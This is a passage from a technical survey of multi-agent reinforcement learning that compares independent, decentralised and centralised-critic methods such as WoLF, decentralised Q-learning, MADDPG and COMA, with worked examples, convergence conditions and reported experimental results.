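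Matignon and colleagues also compared the other four methods in games with several states. In one, two predators chased a prey on a 10 by 10 grid that wrapped around at the edges. To capture the prey, one predator had to be beside it while the other moved onto it. The reward for a capture was 10, and the penalty for a collision or an attack without support was 50. After 10,000 training runs, hysteretic Q-learning and WoLF-PHC made about 40 captures per 1,000 steps, distributed Q-learning made about 25 and plain Q-learning made the fewest. Plain Q-learning also received the fewest penalties, 2,325 over the last 1,000 tests, against 3,333 for hysteretic and 6,109 for distributed Q-learning. The optimistic methods caught more prey than plain Q-learning, but their predators kept colliding because the methods ignored the penalties. All four methods used a constant exploration rate, which put plain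 Q-learning at a disadvantage.

The ranking of the methods depended on the task. When four predators could see each other only roughly, plain Q-learning learned to surround the prey and distributed Q-learning did not. Plain Q-learning also did well on a simulated surface of 270 actuators pushing an object to a goal. After 300 runs it needed about 20 steps, compared with a noise-free optimum of 3. At most 16 actuators could affect the object at once, which probably made this task easier than its size suggests. None of the methods worked reliably when heavy noise and large penalties were combined.

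### Stale experience in deep Q-learning

In deep Q-learning, the replay buffer adds another difficulty because it still holds transitions recorded under the partners' old policies. Suppose half of the a₀ transitions in A's buffer date from when B acted at random, and the other half are recent, with B always playing b₀. The old rewards average −6.3 and the recent ones 11, so A learns a value of about 2.3 for an action that is now worth 11. Some early systems avoided this by keeping only recent transitions or dropping the buffer, which wastes data and makes network training less stable.

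Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two fixes. The first, importance sampling, gives each old transition a weight:

w = π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) now / π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) when recorded

Suppose B chose each action a third of the time when A recorded its a₀ transitions, and now plays b₀ 90 percent of the time and the others 5 percent each. Rewards of 11 get a weight of 2.7, and the others get 0.15. The weighted average is (2.7 × 11 − 0.15 × 30)/3 = 8.4, exactly a₀'s expected reward against the new policy. The method needs every partner's past and present action probabilities, so it suits training in which one program has access to all the agents. The weights can also be very large, which makes learning erratic. If B once played an action 1 percent of the time and now plays it 90 percent, an old record of that action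 gets a weight of 90. When agents see only part of the state, the correction is approximate, because the partners' actions then also depend on histories.

The second fix gives the network extra inputs that indicate when in training a transition was collected. Foerster and colleagues used a short "fingerprint", made of the training iteration and the exploration rate at the time, because the partners' full policies are neural networks with far too many parameters to use as inputs. The network can then learn that a₀ was bad early in training and is good now, and the agent acts on the value for the current fingerprint. This works only if partners' policies change fairly smoothly over training, so that similar fingerprints correspond to similar partner policies. Both methods made replay usable for independent learners in small StarCraft battles. Neither removes relative overgeneralisation, since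 even fresh data from an exploring partner makes a₀ look bad.

### A 2026 comparison with centralised Q-learning

*Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Atif, Haji and colleagues, 2026) tested centralised learning, which seems like the natural remedy, without neural networks. Two predators chased two prey on an 8 by 8 grid. Unlike Tan's hunters, every agent could see the full state. A team of independent learners kept one Q-table per agent. A centralised team kept a single Q-table over its joint actions and trained it on the sum of its members' rewards.

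Atif and colleagues tried all four pairings of methods at three speed settings, with ten random seeds and 40,000 episodes each. An episode ended when the predators had caught both prey, or after 200 steps. The table gives the average episode length over the last 10,000 episodes, so lower numbers are better for the predators.

| Speed | Both teams independent | Centralised predators, independent prey | Independent predators, centralised prey | Both teams centralised |
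|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 24.9 | 54.4 | 113.2 | 48.6 |
| Predators move twice as fast | 17.5 | 30.1 | 71.4 | 40.2 |
| Prey move twice as fast | 22.4 | 61.5 | 96.4 | 42.2 |

Atif and colleagues stress that episodes were shorter with two independent teams than with two centralised ones, in every seed and at every speed. This comparison changes both teams at once, so the shorter episodes could come from better predators or from worse prey. When the prey's method is held fixed, episodes were shorter at all three speeds if the predators used the same method as the prey. Against centralised prey at equal speed, for example, episodes lasted 48.6 steps with centralised predators and 113.2 with independent ones. The data support the claim that centralised learning has no consistent advantage, but not a general preference for independent learning.

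The training budget also favoured the independent learners. There are more than 15 million ways to place four agents on 64 cells, and the state also includes their stamina. Training lasted at most 8 million steps, so most states never came up. A centralised team has 25 joint actions to try in each state, while an independent agent has five. The experiment therefore measures how well each method does with little data, not what either would eventually learn.

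It is also unclear how the centralised teams chose their actions. In the pseudocode, the central learner picks the best joint action, while in the main text each agent averages the joint Q-values over its partner's actions and then picks its best action. If the average weights the partner's actions equally, relative overgeneralisation returns. In the climbing game, this averaging would lead A to a₂ and B to b₂, for a reward of 5, even with a perfect joint table. Centralised methods with neural networks mostly avoid this averaging, for instance by building a team value that each agent can maximise separately. Atif and colleagues note that their results do not cover these methods.

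## Independent learners with convergence proofs

In 2001 Bowling and Veloso proposed two requirements for a learning algorithm in stochastic games. If the other agents' policies converge to stationary ones, the algorithm should learn a best response. If every agent uses the algorithm, their policies should converge. Independent Q-learning meets only the first requirement. Minimax-Q meets the second in zero-sum games but not the first, because it plays the same worst-case policy even against weak opponents. If all agents use an algorithm that meets both requirements, their policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, because each final policy is a best response to the others.

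No polynomial-time algorithm can find a stationary equilibrium in every general-sum stochastic game unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. The main convergence proofs for independent learners therefore cover two special classes: two-player zero-sum games and games with a potential function, which include all games with a shared reward.

### Win or learn fast

Bowling and Veloso's solution was a variable learning rate, which they called "win or learn fast". An agent compares its expected reward with what an equilibrium policy would earn against the same opponent, then changes its policy slowly if it is doing better and quickly if it is doing worse.

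Matching pennies shows why this helps. Two players each show heads or tails. One, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In equilibrium both show heads half the time. Let u be the matcher's probability of heads minus 1/2, and v the same for the other player, so the matcher's expected payoff is 4uv. If each player follows the gradient of its own payoff, u rises whenever v is positive, and v falls whenever u is positive. With equal learning rates, (u, v) circles the equilibrium, and any fixed step size makes the circle widen over time.

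Now suppose that a losing player learns four times as fast as a winning one, in very small steps. From u = 0 and v = 0.4, the matcher starts to win, so it raises u slowly while the other player quickly lowers v. When v reaches 0, u is only 0.2. Then v turns negative and the matcher starts to lose. It quickly lowers u to 0, and in that time v falls only to −0.1. Each quarter turn halves the distance to the equilibrium.

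Bowling and Veloso proved convergence only for repeated matrix games with two players and two actions each. The proof assumes that the players know their exact gradients and an equilibrium policy. It does not cover Bowling and Veloso's practical algorithm, WoLF-PHC, which replaces the equilibrium policy with the average of the agent's past policies.

### Independent policy gradient

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved convergence for two-player zero-sum stochastic games in which play has a positive chance of stopping at every step. Each player sees the state, its own action and the reward, but not the opponent's action. It keeps a table of action probabilities for each state and mixes in a few random actions to explore. After each episode, it does the following:

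1. Add up the episode's rewards.
2. Multiply the total by the sum of ∇ log π(a | s) over the steps of the episode.
3. Move the table a small step along the result (for the maximiser) or against it (for the minimiser), and adjust it so that the probabilities are valid again.

With equal learning rates, the players' policies can cycle forever, even in matching pennies. In a matrix game, the players can fix this by averaging their past policies, because the average converges. The proof that the average converges requires the payoff to be convex in one player's policy and concave in the other's, which is not true of the value of a stochastic game.

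Daskalakis and colleagues instead give one player a much smaller learning rate. The fast player gets close to a best response before the slow player has moved much, so the slow player in effect improves its own worst case. Although the value isn't convex, if no small change to a player's policy would help it against a fixed opponent, that policy is already close to a best response, provided that episodes start often enough in the states that matter.

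If the matcher in matching pennies learns 10,000 times more slowly than its opponent, the opponent ends up swinging between always playing heads and always playing tails. The matcher's probability of heads stays within about 0.005 of 1/2, so no opponent can win more than about 0.01 per round from it on average.

The theorem is also asymmetric, because its guarantee covers only the slow player. That player's policies are within ε of optimal in the worst case, on average over all episodes. A policy from a randomly chosen episode is therefore good in expectation, but the last one may not be. Finding good policies for both players means running the method twice with the roles swapped. The number of episodes is polynomial in the size of the game, 1/ε and a measure of how hard some states are to reach. The slow and fast players' learning rates are proportional to ε^10.5 and ε^6, so for an ε of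 0.1 the slow player's rate is about 30,000 times smaller, ignoring constants.

The players also need a little coordination, because they have to agree beforehand on who learns slowly. Daskalakis and colleagues found in experiments that equal learning rates worked with the extragradient method, in which each player looks one step ahead and uses the gradient there. They could not prove this, because the standard convergence condition fails even in a game with one state.

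### Decentralised Q-learning

Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, removed the need for different roles. Both players follow the same rule, and the two speeds are inside each player. A player sees only the state and its own payoffs, and it need not know that it has an opponent. It keeps an estimate q(s, a) for each of its own actions and a separate estimate v(s) for each state. At every step it does the following:

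1. In state s, choose an action with probability π(a | s) proportional to exp(q(s, a)/τ), where τ is a temperature.
2. Make the slow update: v(s) ← v(s) + β [ Σ π(a | s) q(s, a) − v(s) ].
3. Observe the reward r and next state s′, and make the fast update: q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + min(1, α/π(a | s)) · [ r + γ v(s′) − q(s, a) ].

Both rates shrink with more visits to the state, but β shrinks faster. Dividing by π(a | s) compensates for how rarely the player tries some actions. It multiplies the step by 100 for an action the player picks 1 percent of the time, so all entries move at the same average speed.

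When v barely moves, each state is almost a fixed matrix game with entries r + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, o) v(s′), where o is the opponent's action. Ordinary Q-learning would replace v(s′) with the largest q(s′, b), which changes as quickly as everything else. Neither player sees the matrix, but each player's q estimates how well its actions do against the opponent's current mixed strategy. Each player therefore plays a smoothed best response to the other, and this process converges in zero-sum matrix games. The slow update then moves v(s) towards the value of the matrix game, which amounts to a small step of Shapley's value iteration.

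Because the players keep separate values, their two matrices need not sum to zero during learning. Sayin and colleagues prove that this mismatch disappears.

The convergence theorem has two versions. If the temperature τ stays above some small positive number and players can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions, the values end up close to the equilibrium values. With three actions per player and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound on the error is about 33 times the final temperature for a discount factor of 0.6 and about 460 times for 0.9. If τ falls to 0 and every state is reachable whatever the players do, the values converge exactly, with probability 1.

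The exact version is mostly of theoretical interest, because the temperature τ has to fall extremely slowly. In one test on a five-state game, Sayin and colleagues started τ at 0.07. Their schedule lowers it to 0.066 after a million visits to a state, and halving it would take about 10⁹⁸ visits. The simulated values still came close to equilibrium, much closer than the error bound for such a temperature suggests.

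The result for policies is weaker. A weighted average of each player's past policies converges to an equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't cover the policy a player is currently using. If the opponent's policy converges to a stationary policy that keeps trying every action, the player's values converge to those of a best response, and its averaged policy converges to a best response. The algorithm therefore meets both of Bowling and Veloso's requirements, provided they are applied to averaged policies.

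### Markov potential games

A stochastic game is a Markov potential game if a single function Φ tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its stationary policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′ and the others keep theirs, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's value:

Φ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

This has to hold for every state, every agent and all stationary policies. If the agents share one reward, they all have the same value function, which can serve as Φ. Every cooperative game in which the agents see the state is therefore a Markov potential game.

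The crossroads game is also a potential game, although its drivers have different interests. Its potential for one meeting is as follows.

| | Second driver rushes | Second driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| First driver rushes | −8 | 2 |
| First driver yields | 2 | 0 |

If both yield and the first driver switches to rushing, its payoff and the potential both rise by 2. If the second driver then rushes too, both fall by 10, its payoff from 0 to −10 and the potential from 2 to −8. When the drivers meet repeatedly and use stationary policies, discounting multiplies the payoffs and the potential by 1/(1 − γ), so a driver's change in payoff still equals the change in potential.

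A game with several states can lack a potential even if each state has one of its own. Only one player moves in each state of the keep-or-send game, so each state is trivially a potential game. Suppose play starts in state 1 and the players make the four switches in the table of deterministic policies in turn, ending with the policies they started with. The switching player's value in state 1 rises by 5, 0.86, 4 and 0. A potential would have to rise by the same amounts, so it would be 9.86 higher at the same policies, which is impossible.

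Selfish learning can work because of the potential Φ. When an agent improves its own value, Φ rises by the same amount, and Φ cannot rise forever. Once no agent can raise Φ alone, each agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies, so the agents are at a stationary Nash equilibrium.

This argument assumes that agents change their policies one at a time, but independent learners all change theirs at once. If both drivers yield, each would gain by rushing, but if both switch to rushing, the potential drops from 0 to −8. Small steps avoid the problem. If both drivers instead raise their probability of rushing from 0 to 0.1, the potential rises to 0.28.

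Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, therefore make the policy the slow part. Each agent sees the state and its own rewards, and updates two tables:

- The fast update moves q(s, a) towards r + γ Σ π(b | s′) q(s′, b), which estimates the value of the agent's current policy.
- The slow update moves π(s) a small step towards the action with the highest q(s, a).

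The agents also act at random with a fixed probability. Because the policies change slowly, the Q-values have time to adjust to them, and each policy step then raises the potential. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the policies converge with probability 1 to the set of stationary Nash equilibria, but they give no rate of convergence.

The equilibrium need not be a good one. With 5 percent random actions, two agents in the climbing game would settle on a joint reward of 7, even though they could get 11.

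The theorem also seems too strong as stated, because it allows any fixed exploration rate. The Q-values reflect everything partners do, including their random actions. If both agents in the climbing game act at random 20 percent of the time, each learns to prefer its third action and keeps preferring it. These actions together earn 5 but are not an equilibrium, because B could get 6 by switching. The limit is an equilibrium of the game with exploration included. It is close to an equilibrium of the original game only when the exploration rate is small.

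### One algorithm for both classes

Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, combine the two designs and account for exploration explicitly. Each agent has three parts, which learn at different speeds:

- A fast critic estimates the agent's Q-values, as in decentralised Q-learning.
- An actor moves the policy towards the best action under those Q-values, with a small probability ε of acting at random.
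- A slow critic estimates the value of each state.

The same algorithm works in two-player zero-sum games and in shared-reward games with any number of agents, and the agents don't need to know which kind of game they are playing. The proof does not extend to all Markov potential games. Shared-reward games were the harder case because their equilibria can have different values, so the contraction argument fails. Donmez and colleagues instead show that the shared value almost never falls. Each actor moves towards actions that look better, and the errors in the Q-values shrink fast enough to limit how much they lower the shared value in total.

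The guarantee covers the policies themselves, not only their averages. With probability 1, the most any agent could gain by deviating ends up below 2ε/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward. With the settings used in the tests (ε = 0.002, γ = 0.8 and rewards between 0 and 1), this bound is 0.1, and the largest possible total reward is 5. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the bound would be 40 out of a possible 100. The theorem also assumes that every joint action in every state can lead directly to every other state. In tests with three states, three actions per agent and ten million steps, the largest gain from deviating fell below the bound in both classes, and the algorithm did about as well as the two earlier ones.

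All these methods slow down one part of the system so that the rest faces a nearly stationary problem.

| Method | Fast part | Slow part |
|---|---|---|
| Win or learn fast | The losing player's policy | The winning player's policy |
| Independent policy gradient | One player's policy | The other player's policy |
| Decentralised Q-learning | Q-values and the policies that follow from them | State values |
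| Learning in Markov potential games | Q-values | Policies |
| Actor-dual-critic | Q-values, then policies | State values |

A proof can analyze the fast part using results for fixed problems, such as an MDP or a single matrix game, and analyze the slow part as if the fast part had already converged. Win or learn fast and independent policy gradient use two fixed learning rates, so the ratio between the rates stays constant. The proofs for the other three methods need that ratio to grow without limit, but it can grow very slowly. With the rates Sayin and colleagues used, 1/c^0.9 and 1/c after c visits to a state, the fast rate is only about four times the slow one after a million visits.

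### Aiming for a better equilibrium

None of these algorithms tries to find a good equilibrium when there are several. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, do this by letting each agent broadcast one bit at the end of each training phase. They also take the idea of slowing things down to its limit, because policies stay fixed for a whole phase:

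1. Each agent picks one of its deterministic stationary policies at random and follows it for the whole phase, with some random actions for exploration.
2. The others are stationary during the phase, so the agent faces an MDP. It uses its own data to estimate the value of its policy and of a best response.
3. If its policy is within a chosen tolerance of the best response, the agent signals "content" with a probability that rises with its value. Otherwise it signals "discontent".
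4. Each agent counts how often it used each policy in phases where everyone was content. After the last phase, it commits to the policy with the highest count.

Suppose an agent with an acceptable policy worth U signals "content" with probability (1/2)^(5 − U). In an equilibrium worth 4 to each of two agents, both signal "content" with probability 1/4. In one worth 3 to each, the probability is 1/16, so joint "content" signals are about four times as frequent in the better equilibrium. The joint probability increases with the sum of the agents' values, so the signals reflect total welfare although no agent reveals its own reward.

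The method works in general-sum games, but it needs a deterministic stationary equilibrium within the agents' tolerances, and the keep-or-send game has none unless the tolerances are large. The best such equilibrium must also be unique, and the phases must be long enough for accurate estimates. Under these assumptions, the expected total shortfall in welfare relative to that equilibrium is the sum of a term that grows logarithmically with time and a term proportional to time multiplied by the exploration rate.

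This does not contradict the hardness results, because the method is essentially a random search over all deterministic joint policies. The proof requires the number of phases to grow at least with the square of the number of joint policies. Kiremitci and colleagues used a million exploration phases of 200 or 250 steps each on a game with three agents, three states and three actions per agent, which has 19,683 joint policies. With ten states, the game would have about 2 × 10¹⁴ joint policies.

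### When each player controls its own states

*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) avoids non-stationary transitions by restricting the game so that each player has its own local state, and its next state depends only on that state and its own action. The players affect each other only through rewards, like firms that run separate plants but sell in one market. Each player sees only its own state, actions and rewards, and aims for a high average reward per step.

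In this setting, other players' learning can change a player's rewards but never its transitions. Etesami describes each policy by the long-run share of time a player spends in each pair of local state and action. When the others' policies are fixed, a player's average reward is linear in these shares, so the stochastic game becomes a one-shot game in which each player chooses its shares. At every step, a player updates its estimated payoffs and moves its shares slightly towards the pairs with higher estimates. It revises its model of its own transitions only when the number of visits to a pair reaches a power of two.

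For any reward functions, a player's average regret against the best fixed stationary policy falls roughly as 1/√T after T steps, with high probability. The mixture of the policies that the players used over time therefore approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This doesn't conflict with the hardness of finding a stationary equilibrium, because the mixture is not a single stationary policy. The regret bound depends on the sizes of the local state sets. Ten players with ten local states each have 10¹⁰ joint states, but each player only has to explore its own ten. For the current policies to converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, the rewards must also satisfy a stability condition, which in effect makes the equilibrium unique.

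The proof also requires the influence of the starting state to fade at some minimum rate in every local chain, whatever policy the player uses. Otherwise the share of time a player spends in each state would adjust too slowly as its policy changes.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The proofs cover algorithms that store a separate entry for every state, and the algorithms for zero-sum and potential games have to visit each state repeatedly. The main test games have three to five states, while even Littman's toy soccer game has 760.

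Grid soccer also fails most of the conditions on reachability. Donmez and colleagues require every state to lead directly to all the others, but a player moves at most one square at a time. The state never changes if both players stand still, which rules out the exact version of decentralised Q-learning, but the approximate version still applies because some sequence of moves connects any two positions. Maheshwari and colleagues require one joint action that, repeated forever, would take the game through every state, and cooperative grid games such as pursuit usually have no such action.

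The proofs require every agent to see the full state, except in Etesami's model, where players need only their local states. The other proofs would not cover Tan's hunters, who could not see distant partners, even though their rewards could be shared. Etesami's model excludes hunters who chase the same prey, because one hunter's move changes where the prey is for the other.

Exploration is a problem too. The policy-gradient method can neglect hard-to-reach states, and its bound gets worse as they get harder to reach. Constant random actions help agents keep learning but move the final policies away from equilibrium. With long planning horizons, the guarantee for actor-dual-critic is therefore weak unless exploration is very rare, which slows learning.

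Although the agents learn independently, someone has to choose their algorithms and learning rates to meet the conditions of the convergence theorems. In Maheshwari and colleagues' theorem, every agent's policy must eventually change much more slowly than every other agent's Q-values, so one agent with a fast policy update violates the condition. The theorem for decentralised Q-learning covers an opponent that is stationary or runs the same algorithm, but not one that learns in some other way.

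## Centralised critics in COMA and MADDPG

MADDPG and COMA, published within weeks of each other in 2017, apply centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) to actor-critic learning. Each agent's actor uses only that agent's observations, while the critic, which is needed only during training, uses information from all agents. A Q-learner can't use this extra information as easily, because it chooses actions from its Q-values and would still need the information after training.

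### What knowing every action fixes

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, base MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) on this identity, which holds for any two sets of policies π and π′:

P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ, π₁, …, πₙ) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ, π₁′, …, πₙ′)

Lowe and colleagues conclude that the environment is stationary even while the policies change, so a stored transition that includes every agent's actions remains valid.

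The Q-values still change with the policies, sometimes by a lot. Suppose the two drivers at the crossroads meet every day, the discount factor is 0.9 and the first driver always rushes. If the second always yields, the first driver's Q-value for (rush, yield) is 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. If the second driver switches to always rushing, every later meeting ends in a crash, and the Q-value of the same joint action falls to 2 + 0.9 × (−100) = −88. MADDPG's critic therefore has to track the other agents' policies as they change, and its update needs those policies as an input.

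### The MADDPG update

Agent i's policy μᵢ is deterministic and turns its observation oᵢ into a continuous action, such as a force. Its critic Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ) takes all the actions and some state information x, for example everyone's observations. Training repeats three steps:

1. Store the transition (x, a₁, …, aₙ, r₁, …, rₙ, x′) in a replay buffer.
2. For a stored transition, work out the action aₖ′ that each agent k would now take at x′, using slowly updated copies of the policies. Move Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ) towards rᵢ + γ Qᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, aₙ′), where Qᵢ′ is a slowly updated copy of the critic.
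3. Change the parameters of μᵢ along the average of ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ), where the second gradient is with respect to aᵢ, at aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ).

In step 3, the critic's gradient shows how to change the action to raise its value, and the policy's gradient shows how to change the parameters to produce that action. Step 2 combines old rewards and next states, which are still valid, with up-to-date next actions. Step 3 instead takes the other agents' actions from the buffer, which holds up to a million transitions, so the actor learns to respond to a mixture of their past policies.

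Each agent has its own critic, trained on its own reward, so MADDPG also works when agents compete. Training a critic requires every agent's policy, which an opponent might not reveal. Lowe and colleagues therefore let each agent learn a model of every other agent's policy from that agent's observed actions. In a cooperative test, agents with these models succeeded as often as agents with the true policies, even though one of the models was quite inaccurate.

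A competitor can also overfit to one opponent and fail when that opponent changes. To prevent this, each agent can train several sub-policies and pick one at random for each episode. Against single-policy opponents, an adversary with such an ensemble held the goal for 5.55 frames instead of 4.25 in one task and 8.35 instead of 7.94 in another.

### Experiments in the particle world

Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG in a simple two-dimensional world where agents move and sometimes send signals. In one task, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the target, and a listener has to go there. After 25,000 episodes, MADDPG's listener reached the target in 84.0 percent of episodes. The best alternative was to have each agent independently run DDPG, the single-agent method that MADDPG extends, which succeeded in 32.0 percent. The other four independent methods scored between 13.6 and 24.8 percent.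 Their listeners learned to ignore the speaker and wait in the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues think the main reason for the failure is that a speaker who says the right thing is still penalised when the listener goes the wrong way.

The competitive tasks paired teams trained by either method with opponents trained by either method. In physical deception, a team of two tries to reach a target without revealing which of two landmarks it is. In covert communication, Alice sends Bob one of two messages while Eve listens in, so a random guess is right half the time. In predator-prey, three predators chase faster prey, and the table gives the number of times they touch the prey per episode.

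| Team | Opponent | Deception: team / adversary success | Covert messages: Bob / Eve correct | Touches, prey 30% faster | Touches, prey 100% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% / 39.2% | 96.5% / 52.1% | 11.0 | 0.202 |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% / 16.4% | 96.8% / 44.4% | 16.1 | 0.405 |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% / 59.0% | 65.3% / 64.3% | 10.3 | 0.298 |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% / 38.6% | 92.7% / 67.6% | 9.4 | 0.321 |

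The deception and communication results clearly favour MADDPG, whichever opponent the team faces. The predator-prey results are weaker evidence. Lowe and colleagues compare 16.1 touches for MADDPG predators chasing DDPG prey with 10.3 for DDPG predators chasing MADDPG prey, so both sides differ. Against the same MADDPG prey, MADDPG predators score 11.0 and DDPG predators 10.3, and the MADDPG predators do worse when the prey is twice as fast. These tasks were also run with only three random seeds, against ten for deception and communication. In a cooperative task where agents spread out over landmarks, MADDPG cut collisions from 0.375 to 0.209 per episode with three agents, but only from 1.585 to 1.366 with six.

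MADDPG also inherits DDPG's tendency to overestimate action values. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (Ackermann et al., 2019) compared its critic's estimates with actual returns and found that they were often too high, especially early in training. The actor moves towards actions whose values the critic overestimates, and the next critic update includes the error in its target. The paper's method, MATD3, gives each agent two centralised critics and uses the lower estimate in the target. It beat MADDPG in three of four competitive tasks. It did worse in covert communication, where changing the code quickly helps, because it updates its policies only once for every two critic updates.

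### COMA's counterfactual baseline

When a team shares one reward, each agent has to work out how much its own action contributed. This is the credit assignment problem. An older solution, difference rewards, subtracts the reward that the team would have received if the agent had taken some default action. This usually requires extra simulations and a sensible default. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced both with a centralised critic in their method COMA. Agent i's credit for its part in the joint action a is:

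Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(c | hᵢ) Q(s, (c, a₋ᵢ))

The sum runs over every action c that agent i could have taken, with the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ held fixed, and hᵢ is agent i's own history. All agents share one critic. For each agent, it takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one Q-value for each of that agent's own actions. With five agents and ten actions each, the critic has 10 outputs instead of 100,000, one for each joint action.

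The climbing game shows how credit differs between agents. If both agents choose at random, the average reward is −3.44. An ordinary baseline subtracts this average and gives both agents the same signal.

| Joint action | Reward | Ordinary credit to each agent | COMA's credit to A | COMA's credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a₀, b₀) | 11 | 14.44 | 17.33 | 17.33 |
| (a₂, b₁) | 6 | 9.44 | 11.67 | 2.33 |
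| (a₀, b₂) | 0 | 3.44 | −1.67 | 6.33 |

The joint action (a₀, b₂) gives a reward of 0. Against b₂, A's three actions give 0, 0 and 5, an average of 1.67, so a₀ gets negative credit. Against a₀, B's three actions give 11, −30 and 0, an average of −6.33, so b₂ gets positive credit.

The baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, because it doesn't depend on the agent's own action. Its expected contribution is the baseline times Σ π(c) ∇ log π(c) = Σ ∇π(c), which is 0 because the probabilities always add up to 1. In the climbing game, COMA's average credit to A for a₀, a₁ and a₂ against a random partner is −2.9, −4.2 and 7.1. These are the averages an independent learner would find, each raised by 3.44. COMA therefore pushes A towards a₂, as independent learning does, and relative overgeneralisation remains.

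Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small StarCraft battles in which each unit was an agent with a short field of view. "Local V" and "local Q" are independent actor-critic methods whose critics estimate state values and Q-values, respectively, from one agent's observations. "Central V" learns the value of the full state, and "central QV" uses a joint Q-value with that state value as the baseline. The table shows average win percentages over 35 runs and includes a hand-coded rule for comparison.

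| Battle | Hand-coded | Local V | Local Q | Central V | Central QV | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 47 | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 18 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 19 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

COMA's counterfactual baseline raised the win rate by 4 to 10 percentage points over central QV. The larger gap between local and central critics is harder to interpret, because the local critics also shared layers with the actor while the central ones had separate networks. In the hardest battle, COMA won less often than the hand-coded rule. Foerster and colleagues describe COMA as competitive with controllers that command all units and see the whole map, but that comparison uses COMA's best run. That run won only 65 percent of the dragoon and zealot battles, against 90 percent for the best such controller.

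### Equal gradients, higher variance

In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) studied teams with a shared reward and tested the widespread assumptions that a centralised critic helps agents cooperate and makes training more stable. They proved that centralised and decentralised critics give the actors the same expected gradient if the critics have converged to the true values of the current policies, the agents' histories have a fixed maximum length, and all actors use the same kind of parameterised policy.

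Once a decentralised critic has converged, its Q-value is the average of the centralised critic's Q-value over everything the other agents might have seen and done. With a centralised critic, the value used in each policy update changes when the other agents act differently. The actor still sees only its own history, so over many updates these values average out to the decentralised critic's value. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments on the climbing game, the centralised critic could learn that the best joint action is worth 11, but over 50 runs agents trained with either critic settled on the joint action worth 5. A single controller choosing for both agents found the joint action worth 11.

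They also proved that the gradient has at least as much variance with a centralised critic as with decentralised critics. The variance is easy to calculate in their Morning Game, where one agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn 0. If both agents choose uniformly at random, the first agent's gradient estimate with respect to its probability of choosing cereal is the critic's value times 2 if it chose cereal and times −2 if it chose pickles.

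| Signal from the critic | Cereal, milk | Pickles, milk | Cereal, vodka | Pickles, vodka | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised Q | 6 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 9 |
| Decentralised Q | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Centralised Q with COMA's baseline | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Decentralised Q with its own average as baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four signals have the same average. COMA's baseline removes the variance from the agent's own choice, but not the variance from its partner's. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) shows that, in general, the variance comes from the state, the other agents' actions and the agent's own action, and that a baseline can reduce only the part from the agent's own action. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another remedy, in which the centralised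 critic averages over the other players' actions. In the Morning Game, this would turn the centralised values into the decentralised ones.

Lowe and colleagues had argued the opposite about variance. In their example, each of N agents picks 0 or 1 at random, and the team is rewarded only if all pick 1. A gradient estimated from a single sample points the right way with probability 1/2ᴺ, about 0.1 percent for ten agents. An exact centralised critic doesn't improve this, because the value of the sampled joint action is the reward. An exact decentralised critic gives the right direction unless every agent picks 0, so with ten agents it is right 99.9 percent of the time. But that critic is hard to learn, because an agent that picks 1 gets the reward only once in 512 tries on average.

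Lyu and colleagues compared the two kinds of critic on a wide range of tasks, mostly with 20 runs per method:

- In most of them, including StarCraft battles and a predator-prey game, the two performed about equally.
- In Dec-Tiger, two agents can listen for a tiger before they open one of two doors, and they do best by opening the safe door together. Agents with a centralised critic learned to skip listening and open an agreed door at once. Agents with decentralised critics did better.
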